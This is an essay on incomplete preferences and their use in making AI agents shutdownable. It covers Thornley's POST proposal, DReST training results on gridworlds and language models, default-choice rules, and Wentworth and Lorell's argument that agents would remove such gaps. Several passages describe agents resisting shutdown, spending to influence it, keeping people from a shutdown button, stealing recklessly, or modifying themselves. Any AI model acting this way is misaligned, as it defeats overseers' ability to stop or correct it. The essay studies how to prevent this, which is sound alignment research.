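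Nielsen and Rigotti also count reversals, in which someone states a strict preference and then chooses the other gamble when forced. If these reveal gaps that people are unaware of, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. This figure deserves little weight, because each person made nearly 50 comparisons twice, and someone who made a mistake in 5 per cent of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Reversals were most common on the pairs that other people found hardest to rank. Gaps could explain this, but so could mistakes, since people make more of them on difficult questions.

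Halevy and colleagues criticise the payment scheme because it does not strictly reward honest answers. They add that people who positively want to randomise cannot train the estimate to do so. Still, the people who said "I don't know" had at least some reason to mean it. A verbal report is still evidence about what someone thinks of their own preferences, and an opponent who asks what the agent does will want to see a matching difference in behaviour.

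### Repeated and counterfactual menus

Only the postponement test can yield a result from a single choice. The tests that use sweetening, choice sets and offers to trade all compare what an agent does on one menu with what it does, or would do, on another. In the postponement test, someone who turns down A+ and B+ today in order to choose between A and B tomorrow is not maximising expected utility, provided they expect to learn nothing in the meantime. But an observer can't tell from the choice what they expect to learn, and the behaviour shows an inclination to delay rather than a preferential gap itself.

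To compare choices across menus, an experimenter can offer the menus one after another. The agent may then learn, tire or change its mind between choices, and such drift could explain the results. It may also remember its earlier choices and try to be consistent. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask for decisions on all the menus together and carry out only one of them, selected at random. Cettolin and Riedl's series of lotteries and the ranges in the experiment on shapes come close to this. Drift is less of a problem here, because a maximiser who answers everything at once should use the same probability throughout.

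Asking for all the choices together causes a different problem, because the whole list of choices is then itself an option. Suppose a student reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for a bet, and the experimenter randomly draws a lottery whose chance of winning is in that range. The student gets the bet half of the time and otherwise gets a lottery whose chance of winning averages 50 per cent. If the student had answered 50 per cent instead, they would get the bet when the lottery's chance was below 50 per cent and the lottery when it was above. They would still get the bet half of the time, but the lotteries they received would average 52.5 per cent, so the single number is better however likely the bet is to win.

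A student who saw this would give single numbers whether or not they had a gap. Halevy and colleagues therefore assume that people treat each question separately, and regard their results as a lower bound on how often preferences are incomplete. Tests with counterfactual menus work only on agents that don't treat the test as one large choice.

So we can give Thornley's opponent the example of behaviour they want, but it consists of what one agent chooses from several menus, starting from the same state each time. We can observe this in a computer program by restoring its state exactly, changing only the menu and running it again, but nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they chose.

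## Training artificial agents to have gaps

A program that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it can usually achieve more the longer it runs. The shutdown problem is the problem of building capable agents that never resist shutdown. Thornley wants to solve it by training agents to have preferential gaps between early and late shutdown. He defines a gap entirely in terms of choices, so that a training process can use the definition.

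### Preferences defined by choices

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it "would deterministically choose X over Y in choices between the two". The agent lacks a preference between them if and only if it "would stochastically choose between X and Y", meaning that it chooses each with some probability.

He calls a lottery a sweetening of X if the agent prefers it to X, however large the improvement, and a souring of X if the agent prefers X to it. An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is indifferent between them if this lack "is sensitive to all sweetenings and sourings". The agent then reliably chooses any sweetening of one over the other, and each of them over any souring of the other. The agent has a preferential gap if its lack of preference is "insensitive to some sweetening or souring", which requires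 only one exception.

On this definition, an agent has a gap between the weather bets A and B if it chooses randomly between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always takes A+ over A. The sweetening test therefore defines a gap instead of providing evidence of one. Under maximality, an agent that considers every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gap between A and B even if it always bets on rain, whereas Thornley would say that such an agent prefers A. He uses "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of behaviour because behaviour is what matters for shutdown, and he doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is nothing more than behaviour.

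Taken literally, the definition is so strict that an agent that mistakenly chooses A over A+ once in a hundred times counts as having no preference between them. The experiments therefore measure how random an agent's choices are, rather than classifying the agent as either having a preference or lacking one.

### Why a complete ranking is not enough

Thornley calls the possible lives of an agent trajectories, and measures their length in timesteps before shutdown. He wants the agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, so that it does useful work, but none between any two of different lengths. No improvement, however large, should close these gaps, whereas any improvement of more than 2 units closes the gap between the weather bets.

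A complete and transitive ranking can't satisfy both parts of this condition. Suppose an agent prefers making two paperclips before an early shutdown to making one, but has no preference between either of these and making three before a late shutdown. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent in both cases. Transitivity then makes it indifferent between one and two early paperclips, which contradicts its preference for two.

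The agent will therefore usually care when it shuts down, and may use resources to change the time. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow shutdown or use one paperclip's worth of resources to resist it.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it is late | Chance that it is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
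| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because resisting is worth 1.8 and allowing is worth 1.2. Its designers might try to prevent this by subtracting 2 units from every late trajectory, which makes allowing worth 1 and resisting worth 0. But if the agent later finds a way to make two more paperclips in every late trajectory, the original values return and it resists again.

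Stuart Armstrong proposed continually adjusting the correction so that shutting down and carrying on always have the same expected utility. Thornley objects that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown button working.

### Why the agent would not resist at random

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses randomly between early and late shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside training a competent agent is never certain when it will shut down. Each shutdown time has some chance of occurring whether the agent allows or resists shutdown. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries that cover the same trajectory lengths, and POST doesn't require it to choose randomly between those.

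The gaps alone don't make the agent allow shutdown. We can represent them by a set of utility functions, one for each possible bonus or penalty added to late trajectories. Resisting has the higher expected utility if the penalty is less than 0.75, and allowing has the higher one if it is greater. Maximality permits both options because neither has the higher expected utility on every function.

Thornley therefore adds the principle that an agent with no preference between the possible results of a lottery prefers not to give anything up to change their probabilities. In his example, a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets at an ice cream shop. A customer with no preference between any of the flavours would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, the agent has no preference between early and late shutdown, and resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip in either case,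 so it allows shutdown.

This principle goes beyond maximality, under which an agent with a gap between the weather bets may pay up to 2 units to swap one for the other. Thornley expects training to instil the principle anyway. For example, an agent sent to fetch coffee would waste its user's money if it bribed the barista to lower the chance of getting the left of two identical cups, and training would discourage that. But the user is indifferent between identical cups, so the example doesn't show that agents will also avoid such payments when they have a preferential gap.

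With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for choosing between lotteries that cover the same lengths. The agent takes X over Y whenever

Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l), summed over all the possible lengths l.

Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting it scores 0 + 2 = 2. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths, so the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down, even if it knows that it can. Its preferences between the options it meets in deployment are complete, and the gaps appear only in training, where it chooses between trajectories of definite length.

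Ignoring the probabilities of shutdown at different times makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft almost guarantees an early shutdown, and reduces the expected total from $100 to about $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft pays a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it. It is more worrying if the agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up, perhaps because it has computing time to spare, since the principle that it won't make sacrifices to resist shutdown does not apply then.

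### The training method

The experiments use gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves from cell to cell and collects coins. In one, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown. If it steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent trained with an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coins it collects, learns to press the button every time.

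Thornley and his co-authors replace this with the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It works as follows.

1. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before.
2. In each run, the trainer divides the value of the coins it collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Two out of two is worth as much as four out of four.
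3. The trainer multiplies the result by a factor that falls each time the agent chooses the same length.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the series.

The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length.

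Over two runs with λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin it can reach earns a reward of 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if the run is the same length as the first and 1.05 if the length is different. Always pressing the button therefore earns 1.95 in total, while pressing it with probability one half earns 2.00 on average. Alternating would earn 2.05, but an agent with no memory can't alternate reliably.

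Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, prove that every policy with the highest expected reward is maximally neutral and maximally useful, in the sense of two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (expected coins given l) / (most coins possible given l)

Both sums run over the available lengths. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

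*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that usefulness is relative to the chosen length. In the example, an agent that presses the button half the time collects coins worth 3 on average, while one that always presses it collects coins worth 4, but both can score 1 for usefulness. The measure reflects how well the agent has learned its preferences within each length, but not how much work it does for its user.

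### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues first tried the method on very simple agents in nine gridworlds. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and they needed few extra runs to learn to collect coins effectively. But they navigated only gridworlds they had trained in, so the results didn't show whether the agents would also choose randomly in new ones.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 others. A revised version of the paper adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models' training prompts described tasks such as writing a policy memo, which might score 7 or 6 with the default running time and 10 or 8 with extra time. The test prompts described other kinds of task.

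| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen before training | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama before training | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Llama after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DReST agents were more useful than ordinary agents in new gridworlds, but less useful in the ones they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept them from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

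The language models also received 500 prompts in which they could give something up to influence when they shut down. In one, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of a late shutdown was 40 per cent. Spending time on changing the odds would raise that chance to 70 per cent but lower the scores to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent should never do it.

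Training lowered Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was each model's most likely answer on more than half of the prompts. After training, it was the most likely answer on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama.

This is good evidence that the training affects more than the choices it rewards, but the models still don't behave as the theory requires. Under Thornley's definition, an agent that pays with probability 0.3 lacks a preference between paying and not paying. If it faced ten independent choices like this, it would pay at least once about 97 per cent of the time. A developer could avoid this by always using the model's most likely answer, but the model would then also stop choosing randomly between lengths.

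### The gap has to show in behaviour

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, discussed a choice rule that Petersen had proposed for agents with preferential gaps. He distinguished the preferences that go into such a rule from those that the agent's behaviour reveals, and argued that a solution to the shutdown problem needs gaps in the revealed preferences.

An agent's ranking may have a gap between plans that end with someone pressing its shutdown button and plans that leave the button unpressed. Both kinds of plan are then permissible, so the agent can choose one in which nobody presses the button and carry it out, if necessary by keeping people away from the button. The gap therefore doesn't ensure that people can shut the agent down. They need an agent that won't spend resources on getting the button pressed or on keeping it unpressed, but still works towards better results in either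 case.

Thornley's definition avoids part of this problem because it concerns only what the agent chooses. But choosing randomly when neither option requires giving anything up is different from refusing to give something up to get one of them, so the prompts about influencing shutdown test Wentworth's requirement more directly than the neutrality scores do.

### Gap, indifference or a habit of randomising

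Random choice between one short trajectory and one long trajectory is equally consistent with indifference and a preferential gap. To make an agent indifferent between certain lotteries, Thornley would also start by training it to choose randomly between them. Only his second step, training it to reliably choose any sweetened version of one lottery over the other, distinguishes indifference from a gap.

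The language models passed a version of the sweetening test. Qwen and Llama reliably chose the better result within each length, but mixed almost evenly between the two lengths even though the scores on offer varied from prompt to prompt. An indifferent model would have mixed evenly only when the two lengths were equally good, so on Thornley's definition Qwen and Llama have a gap. Raising the best available score at one length raises c and m together and leaves c/m unchanged, so the reward doesn't train the models to favour that length.

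Mixing between lengths is also the best way to earn the training reward. In the two-run example, mixing earns 2.00 and always choosing one length earns 1.95, so an agent that wanted only this reward would have a complete ranking of policies with mixing at the top. It would randomise because varying its choices earns more reward and it can't remember what it chose before. A trained agent need not want its reward, but showing it a record of its earlier choices could test whether it does. An agent that wanted the reward would use the record to alternate, while an agent with a gap would have no reason to.

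Thornley's definition does not distinguish an agent with a preferential gap from one that merely has a habit of randomising, as long as they make the same choices. The two might behave differently when changing the time of shutdown lowers the score, which a model that merely randomised would do about half the time. Qwen did so less often. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, it also favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at every length, and did so about half the time when this left the score unchanged. This is roughly how an agent with a gap should behave. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this improved the score at every length, so it may just have learned to avoid the option.

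## Default actions: status quo, abstention and prior habit

Maximality does not specify a default, so an agent with several permissible options needs something more to choose one. It can fall back on a default action, which may be to keep what it has, abstain, or do what it usually does.

The default may depend on how someone describes the situation. We can test this by keeping the options and payoffs fixed and changing only which option is described as the default. An expected utility maximiser will choose as before, unless the new description gives it information about the payoffs. An agent that relies on the default may choose differently, and we can then ask whether it has a reason to.

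### Keeping what one has

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops completeness and represents beliefs by a set of probabilities. He adds an assumption he calls inertia, which is that a person gives up the status quo only for something with a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The theory, first circulated in 1986, is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty.

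In the rain example, an agent holding either bet will swap it for the other only if the premium exceeds 2 units, the amount needed to close the gap. Maximality permits the agent to accept a premium of 1, but inertia makes it refuse.

Bewley wanted to explain why people so rarely bet with each other. If one person thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 and another thinks it is 0.55, each should be glad to bet at odds in between. Suppose instead that the first person's probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.7. The first will sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if it rains only for more than 0.6, and the second will buy it only for less than 0.5, so they can't agree on a price. They would bet only if one person's lowest probability were higher than the other's highest.

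Agents without preferential gaps may also be reluctant to trade. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) models an agent that chooses the option with the highest utility after subtracting a cost of switching. The table compares such an agent, with a flat switching cost of 2 units, to three others. All four hold A.

| Offer in exchange for A | Sure the probability is 0.5 | Range from 0.4 to 0.6, with inertia | Sure it is 0.5, switching costs 2 | Range from 0.4 to 0.6, using maximin |
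|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | accepts | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| B with 1 added | accepts | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| B with 2.5 added | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| M, the coin toss | either | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| C, the sure 4.5 | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts |

The offer of A+ distinguishes inertia from a flat switching cost, because an agent with inertia loses nothing by taking an improvement it can recognise. The last two rows distinguish inertia from maximin. Bewley points out that people who follow maximin would be keen to buy insurance, whereas people with inertia may leave a risk uninsured because they can't tell whether the insurance is worth its price.

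Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says that it would be just as rational to choose a plan that one can't compare with the status quo. In his strictest version, inertia applies only to surprises, meaning options to which the agent had given a probability of zero. The agent compares such an option with what it was planning to do, so if it holds A but was going to swap it for B tomorrow, its baseline is B.

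A farmer whose crop will be worth 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry already holds the equivalent of bet A. A merchant offers 4.5 for the crop in advance, which amounts to the sure payment C. If the farmer's probability for rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the farmer follows inertia, the farmer keeps the crop, because its expected value may be as high as 6. But if local farmers sell in advance by default unless they send the merchant a note, the same farmer lets the sale go through, because the crop's expected value may be as low as 4. The farmer's choice changes with the default, although the farmer's beliefs, values and options are the same in both cases.

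Maximality permits both choices, so neither is a mistake. But a note to the merchant doesn't seem to be a reason for choosing one over the other. Sometimes the default does provide a reason. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If the people who designed the form made the most common choice the default, the employee might do well to accept it. A custom of selling in advance could likewise tell the farmer what has worked for others. But this reason would also move an expected utility maximiser, because it changes the farmer's beliefs about the payoffs. It can also mislead, since everyone may end up copying a poor choice.

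It can also be unclear what the status quo is. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) mention two candidates, the option selected at the previous stage and the bundle of goods an agent starts with. Suppose an agent starts with A, swaps it for A+, and is then offered B with 2.2 added. This offer is better than A at every probability in the range, but at 0.6 it is worth 6.2 and A+ is worth 6.5. The agent may accept if it compares offers with what it started with, but it must refuse if it compares them with what it has now.

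### Choosing from a menu with a status quo

Inertia is easy to apply to a single offer, but on a longer menu several options may be better than the status quo. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, Gerasimou (2012) states a rule under which the agent keeps the status quo if it prefers nothing on the menu to it. Otherwise the agent takes an option that it prefers to the status quo, and it never takes one option when it prefers another on the menu.

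Under this rule, an agent holding A and facing the menu A, A+ and B takes A+. Maximality also permits B, but the rule excludes it because the agent doesn't prefer it to A. An agent holding B keeps B. The status quo therefore settles a choice that maximality leaves open, even when the agent gives up what it holds. Gerasimou also cites Mandler's result that nobody can money-pump an agent that follows this rule. The agent swaps only for something it prefers, so no series of swaps can leave it with a worse version of what it had.

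Masatlioglu and Ok proposed a theory of choice with a bias towards the status quo in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). In their later model, from *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), an agent maximises utility over all its options unless it has a status quo, in which case it considers only the options that appeal to it given that status quo and maximises utility over those.

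Their model allows for an agent that values every bet at a probability of 0.5 but gives up what it holds only for something better at every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Such an agent may refuse to swap A for B with 1 added, and also refuse to swap B for A with 1 added. If it holds neither, it chooses B with 1 added over A. Its ranking is complete when it has no status quo, so its refusals show only that it is reluctant to give up what it holds. To test for a preferential gap, we would have to offer it the bets before it holds either.

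Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch (1989) that comes close to the redescription test. When he let people choose between two goods, almost half took the first. When he gave people the first good and let them exchange it for the second, about 90 per cent kept it. Masatlioglu and Ok also cite later work criticising such experiments. Knetsch's result shows that ownership affects choices, but not whether the owners had a preferential gap, disliked losing things or couldn't be bothered to trade.

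One of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms limits the influence of a bad status quo. Someone who will be homeless unless she takes a job in Boston or San Diego should choose between the jobs as if she had no default. They admit that this is less plausible if her status quo is a job in New York that she is sure to leave, because working there might still affect how she compares the other two cities. They also assume that an observer can tell what the status quo is, which was in doubt in the farmer's case.

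### Abstaining

Walley interprets the ends of a range of probabilities as prices. The lower end gives the highest price an agent is prepared to pay for a bet, and the upper end gives the lowest price at which it is prepared to sell one. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent will buy bet A for anything below 4 and sell it for anything above 6. Between these prices it has no commitment to do either. An agent with a single probability has the same buying and selling price.

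An agent with no commitment to buy a bet may still buy it. At a price of 5, an agent with Walley's prices may buy the bet, sell it or do nothing. Abstention becomes a default only with the further rule that the agent does nothing unless it prefers to act. In Bewley's view, this inertia is implicit in the work of Walley and other statisticians, who assume that nobody accepts a gamble without preferring it to having no gamble.

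Whether abstaining is cautious depends on what the agent already has at stake. Suppose an ice cream seller will gain 5 units if it stays dry and lose 5 if it rains. Buying bet A for 5 would leave the seller with 0 whatever the weather. The purchase has an expected value between −1 and 1, so a seller who abstains by default turns it down and keeps the gamble on the weather. Someone with no stake in the weather would also turn it down, but would avoid a gamble by doing so.

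Elga's pair of bets is a harder case for abstention. Taking both bets guarantees a gain, but maximality permits an agent that considers them one at a time to make the mistake of refusing both. If abstention is the default, that agent must refuse both, because neither bet alone is better than nothing on every probability.

An agent offered A and B could also abstain by taking neither. Gerasimou distinguishes this from a bias towards the status quo. If someone keeps their insurance policy when offered another, the status quo is one of the policies being compared. If someone without insurance can't decide between two policies and buys neither, the status quo is having no insurance, which Gerasimou thinks they may never have compared with the policies.

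He therefore represents deferral as an empty choice set. In this version of his model, the agent chooses an option only if, by its preferences, nothing else on the menu is better and at least one other option is worse. If the menu contains only A and B, the agent takes neither bet. If A+ is added, the agent takes A+, because A+ is better than A and nothing is better than A+. This explains the well-known finding in consumer research that people become more likely to choose a product when a slightly worse version of it is also on sale.

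Gerasimou argues against listing "nothing" as an ordinary option. Suppose an agent chooses an option only if it prefers that option to every other real option on the menu. It prefers w to x and y but can't compare w with z. It will choose w when the other real options are x and y, but will choose nothing when the other real option is z. If we treat "nothing" as something the agent ranks, the agent seems to reverse its preference between w and nothing, although its preferences among w, x, y and z never change.

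But his rule is sensitive to how we describe the menu. Suppose "no bet", worth 0, appears on the menu with A and B. Each bet is worth at least 4 at every probability in the range, so the agent prefers both of them to no bet. Both now satisfy the rule, and the agent takes one of them. If "no bet" isn't listed, the agent takes neither bet and gets 0, an outcome it would have rejected had it been on the menu. Leaving "nothing" off the menu may describe how people think when they can't decide, but it obscures what they lose by not deciding. Deferral is sensible if the offer will still be there later, as it was in the experiments on postponing. If the offer is about to expire, an agent that defers loses both bets, like Buridan's ass, which starves because it won't pick between two piles of hay.

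### Habit as a prior over actions

The critic in the LessWrong exchange had in mind a different default, based on the agent's prior over its own actions, meaning how likely it is to take each one before comparing them. The agent would choose the permissible action with the highest prior probability. If there are no ties, this rule always selects an action, even if the agent has no possessions and can't abstain.

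The rule depends on how finely we distinguish actions. Suppose the agent's prior is 0.6 for betting on rain and 0.4 for betting on dry weather, so it bets on rain. If the rain tickets now come in red and blue, and the agent is equally likely to take either, the prior for each colour is 0.3. Betting on dry weather becomes the most probable single action, so the agent switches to it only because the rain tickets come in two colours. A similar problem arises if the agent has always bet on rain by taking the ticket on the left, and someone swaps the two piles. The agent can then keep its habit of betting on rain or its habit of taking the ticket on the left, but not both.

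A more flexible rule weighs habit against utility. Let q(i) be the prior probability of action i, u(i) its utility, and p(i) the probability with which the agent will actually take it. The agent selects the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(i) · u(i) − (1/β) · Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is zero if the agent sticks to its prior, and grows as p moves away from q. The number β determines how much weight utility has against habit. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the agent does best when a small increase in any p(i) would have the same effect on the total. This means that

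u(i) − (1/β) · (ln(p(i)/q(i)) + 1)

has the same value for every action. Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = q(i) · exp(β · u(i)) / Σ q(j) · exp(β · u(j)), summed over all the actions j.

The probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times exp(β · u). If β is 0, the agent follows its prior. As β grows, the agent comes closer to maximising utility.

Suppose the priors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and B is better by 0.5. The odds of choosing B are the prior odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by exp(0.5β). The agent chooses B 23 per cent of the time if β is 2, and 94 per cent of the time if β is 10. Splitting the tickets by colour makes no difference, because the priors for red and blue add up to the old prior for the bet on rain. The rule does better on this test than choosing the single most probable action, but the problem with the ticket on the left remains.

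An agent with this sort of habit doesn't have a preferential gap, because every improvement to B, however small, makes the agent more likely to choose it. The habit also affects choices in which the agent has a clear preference. A+ is better than A by 0.5, but with the same priors and a β of 2, the agent takes A over A+ 77 per cent of the time. If habit is supposed to settle only what preference leaves open, the agent has to exclude A first and then apply the prior to the remaining options.

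The formula also needs a single utility for each option. If the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, B may be anywhere from 2 worse than A to 2 better, and with a β of 2 the chance of choosing B is anywhere from 0.2 to 86 per cent. The agent now has a range of probabilities for its own act as well as for rain, and still has to pick a number. It could set β to 0 and follow the prior alone, but that would require a justification for following the prior.

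The prior may just record what the agent did last time, in which case the habit wears off whenever one option is better. With a β of 2 and an advantage of 0.5 for B, the chance of choosing B rises from 10 per cent to 23, 45 and then 69 per cent over three choices. If the options are exactly equal, that chance never changes, and whatever the agent happened to do at first becomes its permanent default.

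### Defaults from costly information

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that an expected utility maximiser can have a good reason for a default of this form. Their agent doesn't know the payoffs of its options but can learn about them. Its utility is its payoff minus λ times the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured by entropy. They call such an agent rationally inattentive because it learns only as much as is worth this deduction.

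They proved that its choices follow the formula above, with β equal to 1/λ and each u(i) equal to the option's actual payoff. The prior q(i) is the probability that the agent will choose option i, averaged over its beliefs about the payoffs. This prior follows from the agent's beliefs, the possible payoffs and the price of information, rather than from an existing habit.

The rain example shows how the prior arises. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B and is sure that the probability of rain is 0.7. Without further information, it would bet on rain and expect a payoff of 7. Let the cost of information, λ, be about 9.1 units for each unit of entropy removed (in natural logarithms), so that exp(10/λ) equals 3. Learning for certain whether it will rain would raise the expected payoff to 10 but cost about 5.6. The agent does better to spend about 0.44 on information, which lets it win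 75 per cent of its bets and raises the expected payoff to 7.5.

In this case the agent bets on rain 90 per cent of the time, so its prior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The agent chooses A with probability 0.96 if it is going to rain and 0.75 if it is going to be dry. If the agent had thought the probability of rain was 0.75 or more, it would have acquired no information and always bet on rain.

Describing the options differently doesn't change this default. Matějka and McKay's agent treats two identical copies of an option as one, and calling A the usual choice doesn't make the agent choose it more often. Its behaviour changes only when its beliefs, the payoffs or the difficulty of getting information change. For agents like this one, the critic is right to suspect that apparent departures from expected utility reflect the effort of thinking.

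The result explains how a default could be rational for an agent with precise beliefs, but it doesn't supply one for an agent that needs a default because its beliefs are imprecise. The default of 0.9 in the example depends on the agent being sure that the probability of rain is 0.7. At the same price of information, the agent would bet on rain 70 per cent of the time if the probability were 0.6, and 30 per cent of the time if it were 0.4. An agent that can't narrow its range of probabilities any further gets a different default from each probability in the range.

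### The missed gain

A default can also leave the agent with a worse option than it could have had. Suppose an agent holding A is offered a swap for B and, if it accepts, will then be offered a swap of B for A+. It prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer B to A. If it leaves the status quo only for something it prefers, it will reject the first offer and end up with A when it could have had A+. The rule of leaving the status quo only for something preferred is often called a veto rule, since a single probability at which the swap looks bad is enough to block it.

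Bewley's agent avoids this loss if it foresees both offers, because Bewley requires it to follow an undominated plan, and keeping A is worse than making both swaps. But if the offer of B comes as a surprise and the agent has no idea that A+ might follow, inertia makes it keep A.

Bewley himself gives an example of a missed gain. Someone's future income will be either 3 or 5, and the probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Without insurance, it would be reasonable to borrow 2 against this income and spend it now. Later, an insurer offers 2 units if the income is low in exchange for 1 unit if it is high. The person refuses, because this is a bad deal if the probability is 1/6. But planning to borrow slightly more at the beginning and buy a little insurance if anyone offered it would have been better at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley concludes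 that it isn't rational to ignore the possibility of insurance. He defends inertia towards foreseeable options only for people who can't plan for everything, which includes all of us.

### Would the agent agree to complete its preferences?

Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with refusing to trade in either direction. In *Why Subagents?*, he described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and compared such agents to committees whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee's members would make a deal. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, sets out the argument.

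In their example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Wentworth therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each agrees to give up that veto. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no preferential gaps.

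If one of the swaps comes up much more often than the other, the deal may be bad for one party. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having each veto lapse only with a certain probability. The parties set these probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is then to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni.

Suppose one member of a committee puts the probability of rain at 0.4 and the other puts it at 0.6. A quarter of the time, the committee starts with bet A and can swap it for B, but the second member vetoes the swap. The rest of the time, it starts with B and can swap it for A+, but the first member vetoes the swap.

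| Arrangement | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with A+ | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 4.875 | 5.875 |
| The second gives up its veto, the first does so with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 5.625 | 4.625 |

The first member would reject the simple deal, but both members gain from the randomised one. The argument also applies to a single agent whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6. That agent prefers the last arrangement to the first, because the last has an expected utility 0.125 higher at every probability in the range.

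Wentworth and Lorell claim that this holds quite generally. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them, as with A+, A and B. Such an agent can gain by making a commitment that fills some of its gaps. Otherwise, the agent's options fall into ranked groups, and it behaves like a utility maximiser that is indifferent within each group. They conclude that agents with preferential gaps will tend to commit themselves, or change themselves, until they maximise utility. If they are right, designers can't rely on gaps to keep an agent willing to shut down. Thornley's proposal to use gaps in this way prompted them to write up the argument.

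They acknowledge several problems. Their committee thinks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades, since each member vetoes any swap to something it likes less, even if a better swap would follow. They suggest that a designer or evolution could instead impose the contract on an agent that doesn't think ahead. The argument also assumes that the members agree about how often each offer will come, which restricts how it applies to a committee of probability functions. If dry-weather bets are offered mainly when rain is coming, members who disagree about the rain will also disagree about how often those bets will be offered, and there may be no contract that suits them all.

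Thornley replied that the argument counts only against the myopic veto rule, and that an agent with gaps can follow a forward-looking rule instead. If the agent knows that swapping A for B will let it swap B for A+, it makes the first swap without needing a contract. If it can't look ahead, it never learns that A+ was available, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compared such an agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

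Thornley argues that even a far-sighted designer can't always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent must choose between bets A and B. Either choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, or choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, which is B with a small improvement, and these two possibilities are equally likely. Whichever bet the agent takes, it has a one in two chance of missing an improved version of that bet, so committing it to A or to B doesn't help. If the first possibility instead has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a missed gain to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead.

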